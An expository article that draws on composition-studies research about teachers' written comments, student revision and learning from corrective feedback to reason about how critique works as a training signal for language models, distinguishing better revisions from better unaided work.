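# Written critique as a training signal for language models: what research on teaching writing shows

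## Comments, revisions and learning in classrooms and in model training

Written critique is free-text comment on what is wrong or right with a piece of work, and sometimes on why or what to do about it. Writing teachers have long put such comments on student drafts, and since the 1970s researchers in composition studies, the field that studies the teaching of writing, have examined how students revise. Developers of large language models (programs that produce text by estimating what is likely to come next) now use critique as well. It comes from users who complain about answers, test software that reports errors, and other models that act as reviewers. People expect a comment to improve both the current piece of work and the next one, but a comment can improve the current piece without improving the next.

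Sommers, in *Responding to Student Writing* (1982), printed a student's paragraph in favour of nuclear power. The student argues that environmentalists have ruled out coal and that solar and wind technology is not ready, so nuclear power is the only feasible choice. The student adds that too many people call it unsafe and that it would be a shame to "can" it. Suppose the teacher writes "be specific" in the margin, a stock comment of the time. The student could answer it in two ways. The student might replace "can" with "reject" and "means of power" with "source of electricity", which makes the wording more exact but leaves the argument unchanged. Or the student might ask what exactly the opponents fear, and so discover the problem Sommers saw in the essay, which defends nuclear power both as an unpleasant last resort and as perfectly safe, although each claim undermines the other. The student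 would then have to choose one claim and rebuild the argument around it.

A language model's answer can change in the same two ways. Suppose a puzzle is set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Islander A says of himself and islander B, "We are both knaves." The model answers that both are knaves, and the user replies that this is wrong. The model may then repeat its answer with an apology and a tidier layout, or it may find the fault in its reasoning. If both were knaves, A would have told the truth, which knaves never do, so A is a knave and B a knight. Unlike a student revising an essay, the model can also guess. Two islanders allow only four answers and the user has ruled out one, so a blind guess among the rest is right one time in three.

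### Three things that "improvement" can mean

A critique may improve a revision, which is a new version of the same piece written with the critique at hand. It may also improve the writer's unaided work, meaning first attempts at new pieces with no critique available. These may be of the same kind, such as another essay or puzzle, or of a different kind, as when comments on essays lead to better laboratory reports. Transfer means any gain in unaided work on tasks other than the one criticised. It covers both cases, so a claim of transfer is not very informative unless we know how different the new task was from the old one.

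Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested one small model in three ways. They scored the second answers it wrote after a larger model had criticised its first, and they scored the first answers it wrote without critique. They also trained it on story writing alone and tested it on a benchmark that includes other kinds of writing. The results did not always improve together. When they trained the model in the ordinary way on whole exchanges of answer, critique and second answer, its second answers improved, but it got 35% of its unaided first answers right on knights-and-knaves puzzles, compared with 37% for a model trained without any critique.

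Classroom research has the same problem, because a teacher who compares a first draft with a second sees only the revision. Sommers conceded in 1982 that nobody knew for certain whether comments helped students become more effective writers.

### Faigley and Witte's scheme for coding revisions

To classify a revision as cosmetic or substantial, a researcher needs a rule that other readers can apply. Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published the most influential one in 1981. Earlier schemes had sorted edits largely by size (word, phrase, sentence, whole theme), which shows little about whether the meaning changed. Guislain (1988), in *Revision*, a review of the early research, judged Faigley and Witte's scheme the most robust up to that time. It first classifies an edit as a meaning change (which Faigley and Witte call a "text-base change") if it adds information to the text or removes any,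 and as a surface change otherwise. It then divides each category in two.

Wingard and Geosits (2014), in *Effective Comments and Revisions in Student Writing from WAC Courses*, applied the scheme unchanged to 57 papers from a small American college. The examples below come from their sample.

| Kind of change | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface: formal | Spelling, tense, number, punctuation, format | "child" becomes "children" in an essay on youth sports |
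| Surface: meaning-preserving | The wording or order changes and the information stays | Told to reword a sentence about sport as entertainment, the student rearranges its parts |
| Meaning: local ("microstructure") | Content changes, but a summary of the text would not | Asked whether a game without steroids would be just as equal, the student adds that steroids do harm, though not much in moderation |
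| Meaning: global ("macrostructure") | A summary of the text would have to change | An essay against children's television gains 112 words on the opposing case, which the first draft had ignored |

Apart from formal changes, every kind of change can be made by the same six operations: adding, deleting, substituting, reordering, spreading one passage over several, or merging several into one. The length of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it is local or global, since adding "not" to a thesis sentence is a global change and a much longer addition can be local.

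The summary test also gives odd results for short answers. In the island puzzle, changing "knave" to "knight" for B reverses the answer, so a coder would have to call this one-word edit global even if the model had guessed. The scheme records how much the text's meaning changed but not how the writer arrived at the change, and it does not distinguish new evidence from new reasoning.

A count of edits does not measure quality either. Wingard and Geosits say that substantive revision does not guarantee a better paper. In a 1980 study of a hundred twelfth-graders, which Guislain reviews, Lillian Bridwell found that the most heavily revised essays ranged from the top of the quality scale to the bottom. Faigley and Witte compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes, but the experts revised less than the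 advanced students did. Faigley and Witte thought that the amount and type of revision depended not only on skill but also on circumstances such as the genre, the reason for writing, and how well the writer knew the subject and the audience. With six writers in each group, the study is only suggestive, but it is reason enough not to treat a count of edits as a quality score.

Researchers have since devised many other schemes, often a new one for each project. *UniT* (Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut) describes this practice as slow and costly. The distinction between surface changes and changes in meaning is still the most useful for tracing how a critique affects a revision.

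### How a model changes, and when it does not

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a prompt into probabilities for the text that follows. Song and colleagues' small model has about eight billion weights. Researchers who train models call the model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. Training adjusts the weights so that some outputs become more likely and others less.

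In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt and an answer to imitate, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. A human expert can write the answer, or the model can draft one and revise it using a critic's comments. In the second case, the developer keeps the good revisions as answers to imitate.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without showing it a correct answer to imitate. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a grader gives each attempt a number, called the scalar reward. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For a puzzle, the reward may be just 1 or 0, which Song and colleagues describe as a single bit of information per attempt, and it does not show which step failed. One common version of the method compares each attempt with the average of its group, so when every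 attempt fails, the reward provides no training signal. A complete worked solution carries far more information but is expensive to produce. Critique falls between the two, because it can point to the faulty step without supplying the whole answer.

Most critique that people give to models involves no training. A user's complaint is added to the prompt and affects the next answer, but the weights stay the same. In a new conversation that carries nothing over, the model is as likely to make the same mistake as before. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, with the comment "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4", which redirects the current work but leaves the model unchanged. They contrast it with the judgement "Response A is better than B because it addresses the edge case". A developer can turn this judgement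 into a training example that raises the probability of answers like A, and the change in the weights then affects all later use. The reason given after "because" is lost, since the training example records only which response was preferred.

The wording of a comment does not determine which of these effects it has. An error message may guide a coding model's next repair attempt, and may also shape its later repairs if the developer trains on the record. A critique in the prompt can improve the revision, and perhaps the rest of the conversation. For the model to write better without the critique, some change has to remain after the prompt is gone.

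### Where the comparison with students is weak

Students and language models differ most obviously in their motives. Guislain recounts a 1979 study in which Sharon Pianko watched seventeen writers and saw no major revisions. Pianko blamed a lack of commitment, because the students saw school writing as something to get through quickly and superficially. In a 1980 study, Sommers thought that her inexperienced writers were willing to revise but that their schooling had taught them a narrow way of doing it. Pianko's explanation has no clear counterpart in a language model, which has no free time to protect. Sommers's explanation has a closer counterpart, since a model's earlier training may also have favoured shallow edits.

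Grades also work differently in the two settings. A student reads a comment knowing that the teacher will grade the revision, and Sommers saw students make the requested changes without risking others, even when they sensed that the text needed them. Still, a student can resent or ignore a grade, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning changes the model's weights directly, so a grader's blind spots probably matter more in training. A critique in a prompt, by contrast, usually comes with no reward.

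Students also carry lessons from one assignment to the next. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that language models most lack this ability, because a model loses whatever it has picked up about a user's style when the session ends. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each pupil at the first mistake and having the next one play from written instructions alone. Patel was writing in mid-2025, and researchers have worked on the problem since. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, for example, offers a method for retaining knowledge as a model goes on learning. Developers can also save lessons from one task as text and insert them into later prompts, though Tayal and colleagues point out that errors in poor notes then carry over into later tasks. A model that reads an old critique before a test is still getting help, so the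 test does not measure its unaided work.

Students learn from far fewer examples than models do. Sommers estimated that a teacher comments on about eight papers per student in a semester, spending 20 to 40 minutes on each. A paper can receive many comments, and the average in Wingard and Geosits's nine courses ranged from 26 to 96 per paper. Before training, Song and colleagues' model solved about 6% of the knights-and-knaves puzzles and 0.1% of another type, or roughly one success in 17 attempts and one in 1,000. Patel holds that this kind of training is a different sort of process from deliberate human practice. In a reply to the essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that models learn less from each update and are worse at judging their own work, but he considered these differences a matter of degree and thought they were shrinking.

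Research on writing classes can suggest hypotheses about language models and ways to test them, but its results are not evidence about the models. For example, if students correct only the errors a teacher has marked, a researcher can put two errors into a model's draft, criticise one, and check whether the model also corrects the other. If a good second draft is poor evidence that a student has learned, the researcher can test the model on a new task without critique.

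## Which teacher comments lead to substantial revision

Much of what teachers suspect about their own comments comes from the study in which Sommers printed the nuclear-power paragraph. She and two colleagues spent a year studying the comments that 35 teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma wrote on first and second drafts. They interviewed some of the teachers and students, and had all the teachers comment on the same three student essays. They also typed one of those essays into Writer's Workbench, a set of 23 editing programs from Bell Laboratories. Within minutes the software listed the spelling and punctuation errors, flagged wordy phrases and gave the essay an eighth-grade readability score. Sommers thought most of the teachers' comments looked arbitrary compared with this output, and that their tone was often hostile.

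### Takeover and interchangeable comments

Her first finding was that a teacher's comments can replace the student's purpose with the teacher's own. A student starts with something to say and, after reading the comments, asks what the teacher wants. Researchers call this appropriation, or takeover, of the text. Sommers thought it most likely when a teacher corrects usage and style in a first draft, because the student then thinks those errors matter more than they do. One teacher edited the sentences of a paragraph about the popularity of the Super Bowl between the lines, and also told the student in the margin to develop the paragraph. These instructions conflict, since a student who develops the paragraph will probably discard some of the corrected sentences. The teacher also didn't indicate which task mattered more.

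*Feedback on Feedback* (Treglia, 2008) describes a study in which Sommers's colleagues Lil Brannon and Cyril Knoblauch asked 40 teachers to assess one student's essay. None of the teachers credited the writer with control over the choices in it. Brannon and Knoblauch concluded that the teachers had judged the essay against their own ideal text.

Grades give students a reason to let a teacher's comments take over a draft. For *Comments on Student Papers*, Bowden (2018) and her team interviewed 47 first-year students at DePaul University in Chicago, once after they had received comments on a draft and again after they had revised it. In the first interview, 61% brought up grades or scores. One student called himself a bit of a suck-up and said he would try to do whatever the teacher asked, because the teacher was grading the paper. Others were less compliant. One thought over a comment about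 an abrupt transition and decided to keep the transition. But most of the students liked being told exactly what to do. This complicates Sommers's account, because students may welcome comments that a researcher would say take over their work.

Sommers's second finding was that most comments would fit any other paper equally well. On the nuclear-power paragraph, for example, the teacher had asked the student to be specific, be precise, think about the reader, avoid "it seems" and supply a thesis statement. A student could do all of this without noticing that the essay defends nuclear power both as a last resort and as perfectly safe. Deleting "it seems" from the sentence that calls nuclear power the only feasible choice would even sharpen the contradiction, because it would remove the hedge from the last-resort argument.

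Sommers wanted the teacher to point out the contradiction. That comment applies only to this essay, and the student cannot satisfy it by swapping one word for another. The students she interviewed said that when comments were vague, they had to guess what was wrong before they could fix it.

She also reported that students quite often followed every comment and produced a draft that was no better or was worse. Some took a comment too literally. In other cases the teacher had misread the draft, and teachers repeatedly told students to condense passages that needed expanding. Sommers saw students leave unmarked faults alone, and one of Bowden's students explained why that can seem sensible. He had a B on his draft and expected to wander off topic again if he rewrote it, so he preferred to patch the errors he could see.

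Sommers's article shows that these things happen and how they come about, but it gives no counts, so they could have happened in a tenth of the papers or in most of them. She also does not explain how she judged one draft worse than another.

### Tracing each comment to the next draft

Ferris (1997), in *The Influence of Teacher Commentary on Student Revision*, examined over 1,600 comments on 110 first drafts by 47 advanced university students of English as a second language, and looked for the effect of each comment in the revised draft. According to Treglia, a single experienced teacher wrote all the comments. Ferris classified each comment by its purpose, grammatical form and length, and by whether the teacher had softened it and whether it was specific to the text. She then rated the student's response from 0 (no discernible change) to 6 (a substantive change with a generally positive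 effect).

Martin's *Rhetoric of Teacher Comments on Student Writing*, a small replication by an undergraduate, reports many of Ferris's percentages. Overall, 47% of the comments led to a change that improved the paper, 12% to a change with mixed effects, and 5% to a change that was harmful or made no real difference. The other 36% led to no change. About 41% led to a substantive change, which in Martin's version of the scale means a change affecting more than one sentence. "Substantive" therefore refers to the size of a change and may include long edits that leave the meaning alone. The table shows how the results varied with the type of comment.

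| Type of comment | Example | Improved the paper | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, as a command | "Mention what Zinsser says about parental pressure" | 72% | 12% |
| Grammar or mechanics | "Past or present tense?" | 66% | 22% |
| Request, as a statement | "This paragraph might be better earlier in the essay" | 62% | 28% |
| Request, as a question | "Can you provide a thesis statement here?" | 55% | not given |
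| Information, as a statement | "Iowa law favors parental rights" | 48% | 18% |
| Information, with a question | A fact about adoption law, then a question about the student's view of such laws | 27% | 18% |
| Praise | "A very nice start to your essay!" | 4% | 94% |

Comments that made a request were more effective than comments that gave information. Ferris thought this was because informational comments do not tell the writer to use the information. A student who reads that Iowa law favours parental rights, for example, has to work out that the teacher wants this fact in the essay, and where. When the teacher added a question, students nearly always changed something, but 56% of the results were mixed.

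The largest group, 31% of the comments, were questions asking the student for information, such as whether a problem with a roommate had been resolved. When written in the margins, these were among the comments that led to the most substantive revisions. But Ferris also found that questions often had mixed results, and suggested that students could see they needed to do something without knowing how to do it.

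The high score for commands calls for some caution because only 7% of the comments, roughly 110 of the 1,600, were commands. The teacher also chose the form of each comment, and may have used commands where the remedy was obvious and questions where it was not. Pearson (2022) notes in *A typology of the characteristics of teachers' written feedback comments*, a review of three decades of research, that such studies do not always account for the type of revision the teacher requests. To separate the effect of a comment's form from the effect of the type of revision it requests, a researcher would have to write the same request in several forms and assign them to students at random.

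Gascoigne repeated Ferris's study in 2004 with 25 American beginners in French, and concluded in *Examining the Effect of Feedback in Beginning L2 Composition* that short commands tended to produce successful revisions. Her students wrote compositions averaging 92 words, on subjects such as their eating habits, and received 516 comments averaging four words. Of these, 334 concerned grammar or mechanics, nearly all of them phrased as commands, and 88% of the 334 led to a correct repair. Another 64 were commands about other matters, such as adding detail. Half of the 64 led to a generally positive change, and 28 more to a change with mixed effects.

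These results show that beginners can act on short commands, but not that short commands work better than other kinds of comment. The teacher wrote no requests as questions or statements and softened only three comments, and Gascoigne says that she could not compare types of comment. The task was also easier than the one Ferris's students faced, because a student told to watch the verb endings in a 92-word composition has only a few places to look.

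Commands did much worse in Martin's replication, improving the paper only 34% of the time. Martin coded 238 comments on ten papers, nine of them by native speakers of English, and only nine of the comments led to a substantive change. The study had only one professor and one coder, so it cannot overturn Ferris's result. Nearly half of the professor's comments were about grammar, compared with 18% in Ferris's study, and that alone might explain why there were so few large revisions.

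None of the three studies included students who revised without comments, but a 1990 experiment that Gascoigne summarises did. Ann Fathman and Elizabeth Whalley divided second-language writers into four groups, who received comments on grammar, on content, on both or on neither. Grammar improved significantly only in the groups that received comments on grammar. Content improved significantly in all four groups, including the one that received no comments. Some of the improvement after a comment on content may therefore come from having a second try, and the same could be true of a language model that answers again after a critique.

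### Substantive comments across nine courses

Wingard and Geosits compared courses rather than individual comments. They classified the comments and revisions on 57 student papers as surface or substantive, then calculated the average number of each per paper in each of nine courses. Courses with more substantive comments per paper also tended to have more substantive revisions. The correlation was 0.684, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

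Nine course averages are weak evidence for a general claim. One section of first-year writing had the most substantive comments (about 28 per paper) and the most substantive revisions (about 29). Without that section, the correlation falls to about 0.46, which could easily occur by chance with only eight courses. Some courses did not fit the pattern at all. Political science students made 16 substantive revisions per paper after receiving fewer than three substantive comments, while psychology students made fewer than 14 after receiving 21.

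Even a firmer correlation would not show that the comments caused the revision. A teacher who comments on substance may also teach revision in class, or set assignments that leave more room for it. The papers also went through different numbers of drafts, and each extra draft gives the teacher another chance to comment and the student another chance to revise. Wingard and Geosits did not grade the papers, so they cannot show that the courses with more substantive revision produced better writing.

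Their individual cases are more informative about how a comment leads to a large revision. One student wrote 542 words against testing cosmetics on animals. The teacher marked nothing in the text and wrote four brief notes at the end: the opening wandered, the essay was far too short, it had passion but almost no evidence, and it lacked an opposing view. The second draft ran to 1,200 words. The teacher, a biologist, waited until this draft to comment in detail, making 26 comments on surface matters and 11 on substance. He called the claim that animals and humans are drastically different "patently false". The student toned the claim down, moved it to another paragraph and built a longer argument about unreliable tests around it. She also conceded that some experiments on animals are worthwhile. The final draft came to 1,541 words.

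The teacher followed the order that Sommers recommended, commenting on meaning first and sentences later. Yet the notes that led to the largest expansion, which said that the essay was too short and lacked an opposing view, were partly of the kind she criticised, because they would fit many other essays. They probably helped because they were few, concerned the essay as a whole, and left the student no small errors to fix instead.

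### From understanding to change

A comment cannot guide a revision if the writer does not understand the problem. Nelson and Schunn (2008), in *The nature of feedback*, tested this idea on comments that students in an American history course at the University of Pittsburgh had written on each other's papers. They divided the reviews of 24 papers, each with about six reviewers, into 1,073 single-point segments. They used software that tracks changes between drafts to decide whether the writer had acted on each criticism or suggestion.

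Nelson and Schunn's model has three stages. The features of a comment, such as a suggested solution, an explanation or a compliment, affect whether the writer understands the comment and agrees with it. Understanding and agreement then affect whether the writer acts on it, which they call implementation. They expected a comment's content to affect implementation mainly through understanding, and its tone mainly through agreement.

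Of the comment features examined, only offering a solution made a significant direct difference to whether writers acted on a comment. They acted on 58% of the comments that offered a solution and 48% of those that did not. Neither pinpointing the place (55% compared with 54%) nor explicitly stating the problem made a significant difference.

Writers who understood the problem were 23 percentage points more likely to act on the comment, whereas whether they agreed had no significant effect. They understood a problem more often when the reviewer had offered a solution, pointed to where it occurred or summarised the paper. They understood it less often when the reviewer had explained it, perhaps because fellow students explain problems badly.

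So a feature may help a writer understand without having much visible effect on the revision. Nelson and Schunn give an example. If a feature correlates at 0.4 with understanding, and understanding correlates at 0.4 with implementation, then a feature that works through understanding alone will correlate with implementation at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This is one reason not to dismiss the features that showed no direct effect.

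The evidence is also weakest for the middle of the chain, whether writers understood the comments. Nelson and Schunn judged understanding from remarks that writers made about their reviews after handing in the second draft, and counted a comment as understood unless the writer said otherwise. Many writers left no such remarks, which reduced the sample to 150 problems and 134 solutions. Writers who had skipped a comment might also have called it unclear afterwards as an excuse. The sample was too small for a formal test of the whole chain, and its links are correlations because reviewers chose what to write. Wu and Schunn (2021) add that this study, like most others, measured changes to the document and not writing on new tasks.

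In Bowden's interviews, 35 of the 47 students were confused by at least one comment. They ignored the comment in 17 instances and worked the problem out in 19, sometimes by asking the teacher. In 11 others, they tried to do exactly what the teacher had written without understanding it. Eight students cut the passage or took a different direction. One student could not tell what a teacher meant by "Could possibly?" beside a sentence, and planned to rephrase the sentence and hope for the best.

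A researcher comparing the two drafts could well count that rephrased sentence as a response to the comment. But it would be surface compliance, in which a writer satisfies a comment without getting better at the kind of work it was about. Implementation rates therefore probably overstate how often writers learn from comments.

### Direct and softened comments

Teachers often soften criticism by writing "maybe" or "I think", turning a request into a question, or putting a compliment first. Hyland and Hyland (2001), in *Sugaring the pill Praise and criticism in written feedback*, studied two teachers of English as a second language over a complete course. Praise was the most common function of the teachers' comments, but they often used it to soften a criticism. Hyland and Hyland accept that softening helps the relationship between teacher and student, but they warn that it can hide the message,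 and they describe cases in which students did not understand a comment because it was so indirect. According to Treglia, the six students in the study also found the habit of putting praise before criticism too obvious to be sincere.

Treglia came to the opposite view. She collected 385 comments that two community-college teachers had written for 14 students, some of them native speakers of English, and interviewed the students. Nine preferred softened comments, three preferred direct ones and two did not mind. None of the nine doubted the teacher's sincerity. Nancy, a struggling student from the Dominican Republic, said she lost the strength to continue when a tutor told her that her writing made no sense. Others liked the freedom to choose. Yvette took "maybe" to mean that she did not have to follow the suggestion, but rewrote the passage anyway. Ken, who preferred plain instructions,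 said he might leave the text as it was if a teacher wrote "maybe".

Treglia suggests that the amount of praise and softening may explain the difference. Hyland and Hyland's teachers softened 68% of their comments and gave praise in 44%, while Treglia's softened 15% and gave praise in 22%, so her students may have had less reason to doubt the praise. That is plausible, but two small groups of students are not enough to confirm it. Some of her questions to students also favoured softening. When one student said he wanted only his errors marked, she asked whether he didn't think people learn from positive feedback too.

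The two studies are partly about different outcomes. Hyland and Hyland were concerned with whether students understood the comment, and Treglia mainly with how it made them feel. On revision itself, Treglia reports that softening had no noticeable effect on how much her students changed or how well. Larger counts do not point clearly in either direction:

- In Ferris's study, 54% of softened comments improved the paper, compared with 44% of the others.
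- In Martin's it was the reverse, with 27% against 60%, though only 26 comments were softened.
- Nelson and Schunn's writers acted on 53% of criticisms that came with a compliment and 55% of those that did not.

Pearson describes a study by Ulugbek Nurmukhamedov and Soo Hyon Kim in which 87.5% of the effective revisions followed softened comments. Nurmukhamedov and Kim warned that the softened comments often also gave concrete suggestions.

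That warning suggests that the whole dispute confuses how politely a comment is worded with how much it tells the writer to do. "Can you add an example here?" is polite and makes the task fairly clear, whereas "Be specific" is blunt and gives the writer little idea what to change. The comments that Hyland and Hyland worried about failed because they were vague, and a teacher can be gentle without being vague.

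How far a comment should dictate the revision depends on whose decision it is. In Wingard and Geosits's psychology course, students were learning to write up the design of an experiment, and the teacher wrote "Never cite by title!" and asked for four more summaries of published studies. A discipline's citation rules leave little to negotiate. In his next draft, one student followed nearly all the instructions but left out the four summaries. The teacher then explained that without them she could not see whether his design rested on earlier research, and his final draft included all four. Dictating what an essay on nuclear power should argue is much harder to justify, because the comment would replace the student's own judgement.

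### Features with and without consistent support

The best-supported feature is a clear indication of what to do. In Ferris's study, requests did better than statements of fact, and a suggested solution was the only feature with a direct effect in Nelson and Schunn's data. Pearson also cites a study by Susan Conrad and Lynn Goldstein, who judged 70% of revisions successful when the teacher had spelled out a strategy and 21% when the teacher had not. Estela Ene and Thomas Upton later studied comments delivered electronically and found no significant difference, so the support is good but not unanimous. This evidence is also mainly about whether students make the requested change. A comment that supplies the whole solution can leave the student with nothing to work out, which again raises Sommers's concern about teachers taking over the student's text.

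There is also evidence that comments help more when they refer to the particular text, though how much more is uncertain. In Ferris's study, 52% of text-specific comments improved the paper and 30% led to no change, compared with 26% and 65% of general comments. Martin found a much smaller gap in the same direction, with 60% of specific comments and 53% of general ones followed by improvement. These results fit Sommers's point about interchangeable comments, but text-specific comments may do better simply because they ask for something more definite.

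Praise on its own hardly ever leads to revision. None of the 118 positive comments in Gascoigne's study did, and Nelson and Schunn found the same implementation rate, 43%, with and without praise. This is no reason to stop giving praise, since it seldom includes a request for change. Treglia's students valued it for other reasons, and it may help a writer see what to keep.

The evidence on length is inconsistent. Ferris associated longer comments with larger changes, but Martin's breakdown of Ferris's results shows that 42% of long comments led to no change, compared with 24% of average-length ones. Gascoigne's students did well with four-word comments, though on much simpler tasks. The evidence on questions is also mixed. Pearson finds that they generally lead to smaller or less successful revisions than commands do, especially when they are open-ended, but marginal requests for information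 were among the most productive comments in Ferris's study. Pearson also points out that a question may change how a student thinks without visibly affecting the next draft.

The evidence on explanations is mixed, which is perhaps the most surprising finding because advice to teachers so often recommends them. Nelson and Schunn review one study in which migrant adults wrote better after a teacher explained the feedback in a five-minute conference, and another in which long explanations from classmates made tenth-graders' drafts worse. The quality of the explanations may account for the difference, but neither study varied it while keeping the rest of the comment the same.

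## Whether a better revision means a better writer

Truscott and Hsu (2008), in *Error correction, revision, and learning*, directly tested whether students who revise well have learned anything. According to *Written Corrective Feedback*, Meng's review of 15 studies, 47 students at a university in Taiwan first wrote a story in class from a sequence of eight pictures. A week later they rewrote it. For a randomly chosen half, the teacher had underlined the grammar and spelling errors without saying what was wrong. The other half got no feedback. In the third week everyone wrote a new story from eight new pictures, without help.

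Truscott and Hsu measured accuracy by dividing the number of errors by the number of words. In the rewritten story, students whose errors had been underlined reduced their error rate significantly more than the other students did. Between the first story and the new one, the two groups' error rates changed by virtually the same amount. Truscott and Hsu concluded that success in revising does not predict learning, at least when the teacher only underlines errors.

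The result is understandable. A student who repairs an error after seeing only an underline must have either already known the correct form or guessed it. The student lacked only the error's location, which the underline supplied, and the new story had no underlines. To do better on it, the students would have had to become better proofreaders, and one half-hour of repairing errors that someone else had found is little practice for that.

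Truscott had a stake in the outcome, because in *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes* (1996) he had urged teachers of second languages to stop correcting grammar, arguing that it did not work and did harm. In Meng's summary, he argued that learners pick up some grammatical features in a fixed order that teaching cannot change, and that correcting isolated points produces only superficial, short-lived knowledge. He also thought that students who fear correction write shorter and simpler texts, and that the time would be better spent on more writing. Ferris, whose 1997 study examined one teacher's comments, replied in 1999 that there was too little research to support that conclusion and that clear, selective correction could help some students. She later called for experiments with a control group that received no feedback. This dispute is the main reason so many researchers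 in this field have tested students on new writing, which most studies of teachers' comments did not do.

### Objections to the experiment

Bruton (2009) made the best-known criticism of the Taiwanese experiment in *Designing research into the effects of grammar correction in L2 writing*. According to Meng, he pointed out that the students whose errors were underlined had made few errors in their first story, which left them little room to improve. This objection does not seem very strong, since the same students had made enough errors to do significantly better than the control group when they revised.

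Bruton's second, better objection is that an overall error rate does not show which errors a student made. Truscott and Hsu had printed three texts by one student, and Bruton went through them error by error. The student's most frequent error in the first story, the past tense of "to be", fell by 75% in the new story. The other errors in the new story were unrelated to those in the first. A student writing about new pictures needs new words and makes new mistakes with them, so the student could learn from every underline and still have the same error rate.

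One student's texts cannot show that this happened generally. The student may have had less need for "was" and "were" in the new story, and students in the control group may have improved on the same point. To find out, a researcher would have to count how often each student needed a given form and how often they got it right, then compare the two groups. Bruton wrote that the conclusion seemed to be true, "but arguably for the wrong reasons", and did not claim that the students had learned.

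The experiment was also small, with 23 or 24 students in each group. At that size, an observed difference of zero is compatible with a true effect of up to about half a standard deviation in either direction (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). Truscott and Hsu therefore ruled out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Other small experiments have had similar results. McGrath (2021), in *The Effects of Written Corrective Feedback on Japanese EFL Students' Writing*, had 30 Japanese undergraduates write essays over two months on what makes a good parent, student, friend and teacher. After each of the first two essays, ten students received corrections, eleven received codes naming the type of error and nine received nothing, and all had 15 minutes to revise. Neither time nor the type of feedback had a significant effect on accuracy in new essays. The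 participants were paid volunteers who had finished their English courses, so no teaching affected the comparison, but with groups this small the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. McGrath also describes a 2018 experiment by Karim and Nassaji with 53 intermediate learners. Those who received feedback revised better than the control group, but the feedback had no significant effect on new writing.

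### A larger trial in Dutch schools

*Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing* (Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken, 2012) reached the opposite conclusion with 268 pupils. *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy* (Van Beuningen, De Jong and colleagues, 2019), a short summary of the trial, says that the pupils were in their second year of secondary school. Most came from Moroccan, Turkish or Surinamese backgrounds and had lived among Dutch speakers since they were young. After a brief biology lesson, they wrote an email explaining the topic to a classmate.

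The researchers divided each class at random into four groups. In the second week, one group received corrections for every error and revised its text, and another revised with a code marking each error. A third group revised without feedback. The fourth wrote an extra text instead of revising. In weeks three and six, everyone wrote about a new topic.

The two control groups make this design stronger than most. The third group shows how much pupils gain from a second look at their own work, and the fourth tests Truscott's suggestion that they would do better to spend the time writing. Pupils who received either kind of feedback did better than both control groups, in the revision and in new texts one and four weeks later. Their sentences were no simpler and their vocabulary no narrower than before, which counts against Truscott's prediction that corrected students avoid difficult constructions.

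Three differences may explain why these pupils learned when the Taiwanese students apparently did not. With about 67 pupils in each group, the Dutch trial could detect smaller effects. Its feedback gave pupils either the correct form or the type of error, which is more information than an underline provides. The pupils also heard and read Dutch all day, so they had many chances to notice a corrected form again before the next test. According to the summary, the result may not hold where students meet the language only in class, and McGrath speculates that correction may work less well there. No one has varied these three conditions separately in a single trial, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

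The transfer was also between similar tasks. A pupil who had explained one biology topic to a classmate by email then did the same for another topic.

### Corrections, codes and explanations of the rule

Suppose a student writes "Yesterday I go to the market." A teacher who gives direct correction crosses out "go" and writes "went". A teacher who marks the error indirectly underlines "go", or writes a code such as "VT" for verb tense, and leaves the student to fix it. A teacher can also explain the rule that English uses the past tense for finished events. Researchers call this metalinguistic feedback, and they often combine it with direct correction.

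In the Dutch trial, only direct correction improved grammar in new writing, while codes did most to improve spelling, word choice and other non-grammatical matters. One plausible reason is that a pupil can look up a misspelt word once a code points to it, but cannot work out an unfamiliar grammatical rule from the code "VT". However, according to the 2019 summary, codes produced the larger gains in week six, and the improvement may have lasted longer. *Comprehensive corrective feedback in foreign language writing* (Bonilla López, Van Steendam and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 139 learners of English in which direct correction beat codes in the long run for both kinds of error. The paper attributes the conflicting results to differences in study design.

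They also describe a 2006 study in which Ferris followed 92 students through four essays and tracked 15 categories of error separately. The students repaired a high proportion of their marked errors in subject-verb agreement, but made no progress on such errors between the first essay and the last. They repaired fewer of their other verb errors, yet improved significantly on those. Their teachers had mostly written in the corrections for agreement errors, but had mostly marked the other verb errors with codes. Ferris suggested that copying a correction fixes the current text, but that working out the correction oneself may help more with later writing.

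This finding conflicts with the Dutch result for grammar. It is weaker evidence, because the teachers chose which feedback to give for which error, and some kinds of error may take longer to overcome. Still, it shows that students don't necessarily stop making the errors they correct most reliably in revision.

Explaining the rule has also had mixed results. The studies below all appear in Meng's review, and all tested the same two uses of English articles: "a" when something is first mentioned and "the" when it is mentioned again.

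| Study | Learners | Result on new writing or tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sheen, 2007 | 111 | Adding an explanation to the correction made no difference at first, but helped on the delayed test |
| Bitchener, 2008 | 75 | Correction with a written and a spoken explanation did best, but correction with only a written one did worse than correction alone |
| Bitchener and Knoch, 2008 | 114 | All feedback groups beat the control group, with no difference between them |
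| Bitchener and Knoch, 2009 | 52 | The same, and the gains lasted ten months |
| Bitchener and Knoch, 2010 | 63 | Explanations and mere circling both helped at first, but after ten weeks only the groups with explanations had kept their gains |

Every group that received feedback did better than its control group at first, so there is good evidence that students can learn this point from written correction and remember it for months. It is uncertain whether adding an explanation to a direct correction helps. Adding one to a circled error does seem to help, which again fits the idea that students forget a fix they did not understand.

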